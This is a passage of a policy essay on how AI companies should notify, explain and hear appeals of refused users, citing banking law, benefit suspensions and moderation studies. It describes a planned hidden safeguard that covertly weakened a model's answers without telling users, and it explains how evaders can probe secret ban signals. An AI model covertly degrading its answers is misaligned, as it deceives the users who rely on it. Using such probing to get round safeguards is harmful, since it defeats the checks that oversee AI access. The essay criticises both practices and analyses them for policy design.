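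First Amendment law might require stricter limits. Mark and Scher argue that requiring official approval before a developer offers access to a model would be an administrative prior restraint, a licensing scheme that can stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship boards to require advance approval, but only if the restraint was brief, a court could rule promptly, and the censor had to prove its case. Whether a model's answers deserve the same protection as a film is unsettled. If they do, the government would have to go to court soon after the shutdown and justify keeping the model off, rather than wait for the company or one of its customers to sue.

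## What should a refused user be told?

Users who do not know that a company has restricted their request cannot dispute the restriction or look for another tool. Users of Fable 5 were in this position when it launched in June 2026, because a hidden safeguard weakened its answers about building advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card, writing that it "will not be visible to the user" (quoted by Willison).

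The original wording, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible ways to weaken an answer without fallback: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't.

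Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company said it had hidden the original safeguard partly because this allowed narrower targeting, and partly because users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that a visible safeguard would produce more false positives. Its revised system card confirms that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

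A visible safeguard can do less harm than a hidden one even if it wrongly affects more people. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 100 people, who each lose eight hours of work to answers they had no reason to distrust, while a broader, visible one wrongly affects 500 people, who each lose ten minutes switching to another tool. In total, people lose 800 hours to the hidden safeguard and about 83 to the visible one. The result would be different if no other tool could do the work.

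Anthropic kept the restriction, citing both its terms, which forbid using the model to build competing systems, and national security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Making the restriction visible did not settle that disagreement, but it let affected users see when the rule applied to them.

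### The parts of a notice

A company that has decided to tell people about refusals still has to choose how much to tell them. "Giving reasons" can mean several things, with different risks.

| Part of the notice | What an honest user can do with it | What an evader gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the company has refused or downgraded something | stop relying on the result and look elsewhere | confirmation that an attempt failed |
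| The rule | check whether it applies | little, if the rule is already public |
| The facts the company believes | correct or explain them | a hint about which lie failed |
| The evidence, and how the company got it | show that it is wrong or unreliable | often a guide to avoiding detection |
| How to reply, and by when | send an answer in time | a chance to submit more false documents |

The facts a company gives for a refusal are easy to confuse with its evidence for them. "You opened your account in a country we do not support" states what the company believes to be a fact. The evidence is the internet address, payment card or device setting that led the company to believe it. An honest person can often respond to the stated fact without knowing the evidence, for instance by showing where they lived at the time. Michigan's fraud letters left out the facts people needed in order to respond.

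Telling refused users what they are alleged to have done is sometimes not enough. If the company has mixed up two customers, a person may be able to deny the allegation but not explain how it arose. A partial description of the evidence, such as the date of a disputed login, can help. American courts have accepted similar disclosures in no-fly cases, in the form of unclassified summaries.

### Do reasons teach people to evade the rules?

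Giving reasons for a refusal can help people evade the system, but how much it helps depends on what they could find out anyway. Suppose a company bans accounts because of one of 32 possible signals and keeps the signal secret. Someone with many fake accounts can change half of the signals on a new batch and see whether it survives. Each round halves the number of possible signals, so five rounds are enough to find the right one (2⁵ = 32). An honest person with one account and one passport cannot run even the first round, and may never learn what went wrong.

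Real systems are harder to search because they combine signals, and companies can delay bans to make the cause less obvious. Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have made searching even harder, because an evader could not easily tell whether it had been triggered. But a well-funded laboratory could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models on tasks where it knew the right result, which a student with one question probably could not have done.

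Telling refused users the reason helps evaders by reducing the number of attempts they need, so it helps them more when each attempt takes more effort. Rewording a blocked request takes seconds, so learning that the biology classifier was triggered saves an evader very little. Anthropic already gives developers this kind of information. Reapplying to a verification programme may take a new identity and a plausible employer, so a precise reason is much more useful to a fraudulent applicant. The case for withholding evidence is therefore stronger for verification than for blocked requests, although honest applicants also need the reason more in verification, because they cannot keep reapplying until they guess it.

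How much a company should disclose also depends on what someone would have to do to get around the stated reason. When OpenAI tells a Daybreak member that they no longer have a qualifying security key, the member can fix the problem only by getting one, which is what OpenAI wants. If a company told people that it distrusted accounts whose internet address changed five times in a week, a criminal could keep the same address and be just as dangerous. Companies can therefore safely publish requirements like the security key in detail, but they have a good argument for keeping criteria like address changes secret.

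The argument for secrecy is weakest when someone evading the rules would already know the reason for the refusal. A user who signed up from Russia through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, learns almost nothing from being told that the company thinks they signed up from Russia. Someone wrongly suspected of this learns what they need to disprove.

### What banks must tell customers

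British banks face a similar problem when they close accounts, because a few of the customers they drop are criminals who might hide money if warned. Payment regulations used to let a bank end an open-ended contract on two months' notice without explaining why. HM Treasury found that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost their accounts (*Explanatory Memorandum*, 2025).

HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* normally require a bank to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, and reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. The bank must also explain how to complain to it and whether the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes. The rules apply to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The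 Treasury expects them to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years.

A bank need not send a termination notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use its service in connection with a serious crime. It is also exempt if it cannot complete the customer checks required by money-laundering law, or if it must close the account under immigration law. The Treasury's earlier draft required a bank to reasonably believe that a serious crime was involved. The Treasury lowered the threshold to suspicion after firms objected that belief would be too hard to establish. The lower threshold protects investigations better, but more innocent customers can lose an account without a notice.

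A bank can give less than 90 days' notice to a customer who harasses its staff, or who got the account by giving incorrect information that mattered to the bank's decision, but it must still send the notice, with reasons, without delay. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the regulations make no exception for protecting the bank's reputation or managing credit risk, so a bank needs a more specific justification to withhold its reasons.

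Giving an explanation can be a separate offence, called tipping off. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, people in regulated businesses such as banks may not reveal that someone has reported suspected money laundering, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation and they know or suspect that it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

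The offence of tipping off is limited, but a cautious bank might withhold even a lawful explanation for fear of committing it. In 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office asked a solicitor, William Osmond, about a £4 million loan made by one of his clients. Osmond phoned the client the next day. A jury convicted him of tipping off and of forging a document he gave the investigator, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal in 2026. It held that the offence could cover one strand of a wider investigation, and that it applied even though Osmond had learned of the inquiry from the investigators themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026) advises professionals to assume that any disclosure of an investigation to a client carries a risk.

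Selling access to a model does not normally put an AI company in the regulated sector, so the company usually cannot cite this offence as a reason for silence. It may have a similar reason if it has reported a suspected attacker to the police, because telling the suspect what it found could lead them to destroy evidence. That risk would justify withholding details from the suspect until the investigation no longer needs the secrecy, but not a policy of refusing reasons to everyone whose application fails.

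If a company explains most refusals, someone who gets no explanation may guess that they are under suspicion. The British exceptions partly avoid this problem because they also cover situations such as incomplete customer checks. An AI company could likewise use one short notice for several grounds, but people refused on innocent grounds would then learn less about why they were refused.

### What experiments have found

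Some of the best-known evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where moderators explain only some of their decisions to remove posts. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. But the moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have given explanations more often to users who already seemed willing to follow the rules.

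In a companion study the same year, Jhaver and other colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18 per cent thought it was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, though this is again a correlation.

In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) ran a randomised experiment on 2,190 discussions in a science community with 13 million subscribers. Posting the community's rules at the top of a discussion raised newcomers' compliance by about eight percentage points and their participation by 70 per cent on average. Because chance decided who saw the rules, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Reddit comparisons, but it concerns publishing rules in advance, not explaining a refusal afterwards.

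In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge a loan approval scenario, varying whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether applicants could contest the result. Participants thought the lender informed applicants more fairly when it gave an explanation, and thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight changed either judgment. This suggests that an AI company's notice saying only that "a person reviewed this decision" may do little to make a refusal seem fair.

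Explanations may also affect people who were not refused anything. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two Reddit communities. Users who saw an explanation of someone else's removal then posted more than similar users who had not seen one. The researchers matched users instead of assigning them at random, so hidden differences between the groups could account for part of the effect.

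None of these studies involved access to powerful AI, and none measured whether explanations helped determined attackers. Most Reddit users who break a rule have little to gain by studying how moderators catch them. A persuasive explanation can also make a wrong decision feel fair, so perceived fairness is a poor substitute for accuracy. The better test of a notice is whether a wrongly refused user could use it to show the mistake.

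### The Russian passport suspensions

In October 2026, Claude users reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts right after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. One said he was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

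A user in Georgia published what appeared to be a letter from Anthropic. It attributed the user's ban to "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy and said staff had reviewed them, but it did not identify the signals or the part of the policy they violated. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the letter.

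Whether nationality caused any of the suspensions is also unconfirmed. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Its policy restricts access by country and region and does not mention citizenship, nor is citizenship among its listed grounds for a ban after verification. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also an unsupported country. People with Russian passports who passed would have had little reason to post about it, so the complaints do not show how often the check led to a ban.

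The timing suggests that the passport mattered, but Anthropic may have asked these people for identification because it already suspected them. An earlier wave of complaints, which began on 1 October, suggests that location was the reason for the bans. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that one banned user paid $200 a month and connected through a server in Helsinki. The same article links similar bans in Hong Kong to VPN use.

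Ownership is another possibility. Anthropic prohibits use by organisations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, including through ownership of more than 50 per cent, wherever those organisations operate. Russian media reported in November that a new rule would cut off employees of Russian companies who worked abroad, but the rule dated from the previous year, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). A revised usage policy, announced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), did take effect on 12 November, but that was weeks after the first complaints.

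A manager at MWS AI, a Russian AI company, gave a much-repeated estimate that about nine in ten active accounts of users in Russia had faced restrictions, from identity checks to bans, and that fewer than 5 per cent of those asked for documents had passed. The estimate draws on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, according to Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026). It leaves out Russians who live permanently abroad, so it cannot explain what happened to the man in New Zealand either.

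The evidence he needs depends entirely on a reason he says he never received.

| If the ground was | He could reply with |
|---|---|
| his citizenship | no new facts, only an objection to the rule |
| a belief that he lives in Russia | his visa, a lease or local bills |
| an earlier sign-up or connection from Russia | travel dates, or an explanation of how he connected |
| an employer under Russian control | proof of who employs him and who owns the firm |
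| misuse of the model | an explanation of the requests in question |

He could send all of this at once, but without knowing why he was banned, he might still leave out the document that mattered. Anthropic could also reject his appeal for any of these reasons without him learning which. Outsiders don't know the reason either. If Anthropic bans people for their citizenship, it is applying a rule it has not published. If it treats a passport as proof of residence, it is making a factual mistake about people like him. If it acted on VPN records, many of the bans may be correct. Each notice could give the reason in one sentence, which would teach evaders little because people who disguised their location already know they did.

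### A model notice

The following notice is for an invented applicant to a cybersecurity verification programme. It includes the rule and the fact that led to the refusal, but does not describe the company's fraud checks, such as how it judges whether a website is genuine. It also rules out the identity check as the cause. That information would have saved the researcher refused by OpenAI a lot of guessing. If the company withholds a reason on security grounds, it should replace "This is our only reason" with a statement that it has withheld one and a date by which it will reconsider that decision.

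> We have refused your application of 1 December 2026 for the security research programme. You can keep using your ordinary account. Rule 2 of the programme requires us to confirm that applicants do defensive security work. You told us that you test computer systems for Northfield Security, but we could not find a company with that name in the public register of the country you gave. This is our only reason. You passed the identity check. Software compared your application with public records, then a member of our staff read the application and made the decision. You can reply through your application page until 15 January 2027 with a company registration number or a letter from a client, with any confidential details removed. If you have neither, you can suggest another way for us to confirm your work. Someone who took no part in this decision will read your reply and answer within ten working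 days.

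## What makes an appeal able to correct a mistake?

An appeal works only if the reviewer can find the mistake and has the power to undo it. OpenAI's support staff can do neither when an applicant fails verification for Daybreak. Yet in the refusal message that users quote, OpenAI tells anyone who suspects a mistake to contact support. The only other option is to try again, if the verification page allows it.

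### Retries, new applications and appeals

A retry runs the same check again, so it can help if a photograph was blurred but will usually repeat an error in the company's own records. The security researcher whom OpenAI refused in 2026 retried four or five times without success. Staff had said there were no retries, but the page kept offering them. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* also reports that a colleague on the same team got through after a few tries on different devices, and that Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the researcher at once. The two companies may apply different rules, so this does not prove that OpenAI was wrong. But a reviewer with access to the file could have found out whether the problem was the person, the device or the earlier application for the wrong version of the programme.

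Another user had been approved, but OpenAI withdrew the approval on 7 July 2026 because the account was no longer on a paid plan. OpenAI told the user by email that they could resubscribe and ask again. The user did so with the same identity documents and got the standard refusal message, according to the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*. Several others described the same problem, and one said the site would not start a second check after a first failure. These complaints are unverified, but the user whose approval was withdrawn plausibly suggested that the withdrawal had left the account in the wrong state. Support staff had no power to correct the result even if that was true.

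Some people lost Daybreak Blue access because of a technical fault at OpenAI. OpenAI has not said how many, or whether the fault had approved people who should have failed or removed people who should have stayed. It asked them all to reapply, and anyone whose new application failed to go through could reply to its email with details. A new check is reasonable for people approved by mistake, but OpenAI should have restored access for anyone removed by mistake without making them reapply.

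Applicants refused by Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic mentions no appeal. They keep access to the general models and any lower tier they qualified for. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, although high demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. An applicant who sent the wrong document may get a faster answer by reapplying than by appealing. Reapplying is less useful to an applicant whom Anthropic misjudged, because nothing requires the second reviewer to look for the first reviewer's error.

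Anthropic has also dropped its published list of five reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Applicants for the middle tier instead get a detailed list of acceptable evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, the certifications of two testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Firms can use this list to prepare a good application, but they learn less from it about why an application failed. Anthropic has narrowed its power to withdraw access by tying it to activity that violates its policies, but it still judges violations in its "sole discretion".

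People whose accounts are banned can appeal, and Anthropic says its Safeguards team can investigate. The team can also look at identity check records that Persona holds (Anthropic).

| Decision | What the person can do | Who can change the result | Published time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses Daybreak verification | try again, if the page allows it | not support staff | none |
| Anthropic refuses a programme application | apply again after seven days | whoever reads the new application | targets for most applications |
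| Anthropic bans an account | fill in an appeal form | the Safeguards team | none |
| Anthropic pauses an organisation | request a review | the Safeguards team | none |

Anthropic warns that its replies to appeals are slower than usual. Banned users can export their data in the meantime, but the company may restrict what they get depending on the violation.

### Google's mistaken suspension

On 28 November 2026 a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, when it happened. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix, and Google restored the account within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).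 It said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use.

Google can evidently correct such a mistake within a day when someone with authority looks at it, but most suspended users have only the appeal form. If it takes publicity to reach the right person, people with large followings will be treated more fairly than everyone else, and the company will learn little about the mistakes it makes with other users.

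The case also shows how much the scope of a suspension matters. Many people use a Google account for email, photographs and password resets on other sites, so losing it does far more harm than losing a coding tool. Google says it normally warns a user who misuses Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only that service. It locks the whole account over a suspected hijacking, which makes more sense, since a thief with access to the owner's email could do great damage. Google is now expanding verification by text message so that more owners can unlock their own accounts. This can establish who controls an account without a reviewer, but not whether someone misused a model.

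### Do human reviewers catch the software's errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that promising it can make a faulty system look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that their form of oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm.

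Later experiments support part of his case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

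By contrast, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The two results are compatible, because people may give too much weight to bad advice from any source. An AI company that replaces the classifier's label with a colleague's recommendation would therefore not necessarily make an appeal more independent.

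Appeals seem more able to correct mistakes when the reviewer has information that the software lacked. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers, who also had the details of each report, were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination tended to do better where the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

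A reviewer of a biology or cybersecurity request is most likely to have that advantage after reading the user's explanation and any supporting documents. Michigan's investigators lacked it when they applied the same rules as the software. A company could ask reviewers to write down their view of the request and the reply before they see the classifier's score. It could also mix in cases it knows the classifier got wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

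### Meta and appeals heard by AI

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed and lost a week later. Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on a New York Times investigation). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

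It is unclear how many appeals AI now decides. According to Constantin, Meta announced in March that AI would take on more of them. But EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that Meta expected people to keep a large role in account appeals. Meta (2026) promised to introduce its new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

Meta says the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. It also says that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If the comparison is fair, AI may well be better at making the first decision, but that does not show that it should decide the appeal. Suppose a system wrongly bans 1,000 people and they all appeal. A reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of the mistakes leaves 200 people wrongly banned. A second system trained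 on similar examples might repeat 800 of the mistakes, even if it is just as accurate as the human reviewer across all accounts. Appeals should be judged by how many known mistakes they correct, which Meta's 13 per cent does not measure.

Some appeals need facts from outside the account. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that organises Juneteenth celebrations, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. A reviewer who looked only at the posts could not have known who had made them. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but she recovered the accounts only after a newspaper intervened.

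The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, is a sort of outside reviewer for some of Meta's moderation decisions. In June the Board raised "due process concerns" about account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). On 2 December it took up another case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, 2026, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*). The Board can use a few such cases to press for better rules, but it cannot hear everyone Meta has banned.

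### Reviewers from outside the company

Independent dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act can take many more cases. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed, but platforms do not have to follow their rulings. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases.

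One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, charges the platform €95 per case and the user €5, which it refunds if the user wins. According to its first transparency report, in 2025, more than three-quarters of its roughly 1,500 decisions went against the platform. Many were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the figure is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong. But without the default rule, a company could defeat any outside review by withholding the content.

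An AI company might object that the file contains its methods for detecting attackers. American law deals with a similar objection in a field where mistakes could be just as dangerous. People who want to work with agents such as Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria must first pass an FBI security risk assessment under the Federal Select Agent Program. Someone who is refused has 180 days to appeal in writing to the responsible federal department, and a laboratory refused registration has 30 days. The department may consider information without showing it to the person if disclosure could compromise national security or a criminal investigation.

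The applicant gets no access to the pathogen during the appeal, so the appeal creates little extra risk. Most of the disqualifying grounds are also matters of record, such as a serious criminal conviction or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, so an honest applicant has something definite to disprove. AI companies could offer the same kind of review to biologists they refuse, since the danger of the work is a good reason to withhold access during an appeal but not to refuse to hear it.

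### Who has to produce the evidence?

American trusted traveller schemes resemble AI verification programmes in an important way. They give vetted people faster airport security or border checks, and those refused can still travel with ordinary screening. GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2024) examined refusals and reviews from October 2019 to March 2023. (GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

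In the PreCheck scheme run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), databases may show that someone was arrested but not that a court dismissed the case, so the TSA gives people 60 days to supply the missing record. Of 2,238 refused applicants who asked for a correction, 75 per cent proved eligible, as did 73 per cent of 946 members whom the TSA had found ineligible. Decisions took ten days on average. These appeals succeed so often partly because the question is narrow and one court document can settle it.

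Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs four others, including Global Entry. Its ombudsman granted 39 per cent of 76,183 requests, including the 16 per cent of all requests that won only an interview. The ombudsman can also admit someone who does not strictly meet the criteria, for example because a conviction is decades old. This helps where a rule is too blunt, but it means a request can succeed even when the original decision was not a mistake. CBP made about 251,000 refusals and revocations in the same period, so roughly three in ten led to a request for review, although the two counts do not match case by case.

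CBP's letters sometimes gave only "criminality" as the reason. In 2018 the agency accidentally removed the instructions for finding out more, and did not restore them until June 2024 (GAO). Travellers could appeal throughout those six years, but many would have had to guess which record to correct.

Both agencies leave the traveller to find the documents. This is fair when the traveller can get them more easily than the agency can. An AI company that bans someone for suspicious activity has the logs, so it should identify the activity before expecting the user to explain it.

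### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

The FBI runs background checks on buyers for many American gun dealers. A refused buyer can ask for the reason, which the FBI must give within five business days, and can then challenge the record. In January 2016 the FBI told USA Today that it had moved its appeal examiners to new background checks because demand had surged, leaving about 7,100 appeals waiting. A law passed in 2018 now requires a decision within 60 days. Without such a deadline, an agency that needs staff elsewhere can easily take them from appeals, because the people who wait longer have already been refused.

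A deadline also needs a consequence if it is missed. If the FBI has not finished a check after three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer complete the sale. In April 2015 this allowed a man to buy the pistol he later used to murder nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The FBI's director later said the man's admission of drug possession should have stopped the sale. Treating silence as approval would be similarly reckless for an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a more senior reviewer, with a duty to report how often this happens. If the ban was over a disputed home address, automatically restoring the account after a missed deadline might be acceptable.

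### The cost of acting before asking

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began stopping Child Benefit for parents whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. It suspended the payments before asking for proof that the family still lived in the UK. By October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. HMRC later found 38 per cent of them ineligible. Another 59 per cent either confirmed their eligibility or had payroll records showing a job in the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

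The travel records included trips that people had booked but not taken. One family came under suspicion after a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The records also missed people who flew out but came home by ferry or across the land border into Northern Ireland.

HMRC knew about these weaknesses, and in its 2024 pilot it had checked payroll records before contacting anyone. For the full rollout it used temporary staff, decided the check was too complicated for them to do at the start, and moved it to the end. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, it cleared 5,327 families, 22 per cent of the total, using information it already held. By then, many parents had received a 14-page form with 73 questions and requests for bank statements and letters from schools and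 doctors.

HMRC told the auditors that staff had made each decision to suspend payments by hand, but their involvement did little to prevent wrongful suspensions without the payroll check. In an internal document, HMRC had also defended suspending first as a way of "prompting customers to contact us" (The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*). It handled more than 22,500 calls as a result.

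The delay itself had a price that one can estimate. Child Benefit for an only child was then £26.05 a week. If each of the 9,010 ineligible claimants had one child, asking first and paying for four more weeks would have cost about £940,000. HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million. On the same assumption, suspending first took about £1.5 million from the 14,156 other families for every four weeks they waited. HMRC backdated payments, but many families needed the money at the time. (The estimate is rough because families differ in size, and because HMRC later accepted confirmation by telephone, which may have cleared some people who were not eligible.)

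HMRC changed the order when it restarted in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, gives people at least a month to answer before suspending anything, and then allows another month before a final decision. It also started with only 50 new cases a week, so a fault would affect fewer people before staff noticed it.

### Interim access and putting things right

Four more weeks of Child Benefit cost the public about £104 for a family with one child. Four more weeks with an unrestricted hacking model could do strangers far more harm, so an AI company will often have a better case than HMRC for acting first. But it can reduce access instead of removing it. Anthropic already gives an applicant for a higher cybersecurity tier any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest. It could similarly move a suspected member back to the ordinary safeguards during an appeal. If a ban rests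 only on a disputed age or location, there is less reason to fear harm during the appeal, though the company may be legally required to block the account.

Interim access matters more when appeals are slow. About three-quarters of the eligible Child Benefit claimants had their cases closed by mid-November, but 7 per cent were still waiting at the end of December. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. It noted that complaints had stayed low. But a family that has spent weeks proving where it lives may not want to fill in another form, so the low number of compensation claims is weak evidence that few people suffered a loss.

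Winning an appeal also does not prevent the same mistake from happening again. The FBI lets gun buyers keep proof of their eligibility on file and gives them a personal number to use at the next purchase, which helps people it repeatedly confuses with someone else. An AI company could similarly attach a reviewer's finding to the account, so the same harmless work does not trigger a second ban. It should also search for other people affected by the same fault, which Australia's welfare department failed to do after losing hundreds of appeals. If the company made the error, it should restore what the person had and refund them for the time they lost.

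### A safe harbour for safety researchers

People who test an AI model's safeguards can look exactly like people trying to defeat them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that the fear of bans and lawsuits discourages independent research. It proposes that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from being sued if they followed rules on disclosing their findings, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension.

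The second promise is harder to keep because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that companies let trusted outside institutions, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or offer an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Companies have adopted the legal part more readily. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published standard wording that other companies can use to protect good-faith AI research.

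Verification programmes now provide some of the technical part, since independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier. But the tier changes only the cyber safeguards, so it does not help someone testing whether the biology classifier can be evaded. Anthropic also chooses whom to admit and can later remove them. Longpre and colleagues wanted outsiders involved in such decisions because a company has an interest in keeping out researchers who might embarrass it. A critic who is refused cannot show whether that was the reason.

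## What must be recorded and checked from outside?

If a company refuses a critic access, it can deny that the criticism was the reason. The denial means little unless someone independent can examine how the company made the decision. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. An outsider can audit a system that nobody can fully explain, provided its operator keeps the necessary documents, data and logs. This matters for classifiers because nobody can say exactly why one stopped a particular request.

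Missing records limit what even a large audit can find. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied about 497,000 records from a public employment agency in Barcelona that used a vendor's platform to shortlist jobseekers. The audit could compare how often men and women reached a shortlist, but the agency had not recorded whom the platform's search left out, which keywords staff had used, or why they preferred one candidate to another. The vendor also kept its matching logic secret, even from the agency. An AI company that kept records only on the applicants it approved would create a similar gap.

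### The record of one decision

To reconstruct an access decision, an auditor needs at least the following.

| What the company keeps | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| the request or application, or a protected copy | whether it was really harmful or ineligible |
| the classifier's version and threshold | whether the company ran the version it had approved, at the intended setting |
| the score | whether the same input produces the same score again, and how close the case was |
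| the rule applied | whether the rule was in force and covered these facts |
| any human action, and what the person saw | whether someone considered the case or only approved a label |
| the notice, as sent | whether it gave the real reason and reached the person |
| the appeal and its result | whether someone new reviewed the case, and how long it took |

For a ban, the first row covers all the activity the company relied on, and for a verification programme it includes the applicant's documents and the results of any database checks.

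The score shows what kind of mistake the company made. Suppose a company blocks every request that scores above 0.02, and it blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question. The researcher sees the same message whether the question scored 0.03 or 0.97. At 0.03, the classifier rated the question as probably harmless and the company blocked it because of its wide safety margin, so the researcher's real complaint is about the threshold. At 0.97, the classifier badly misread the question and needs retraining.

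The company also has to keep old versions of its classifiers working. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within three weeks of launch and its biology classifier within two months. An auditor who ran a June request through the August classifier would learn little about why Anthropic blocked it in June.

### Arkansas: a recalculation in court

Arkansas officials learned they had been running the wrong version of an algorithm only when an expert recalculated one woman's case during a trial. The state's Medicaid programme, which funds health care for people with low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, which used the answers to about 60 of the more than 280 questions nurses asked to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of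 hours.

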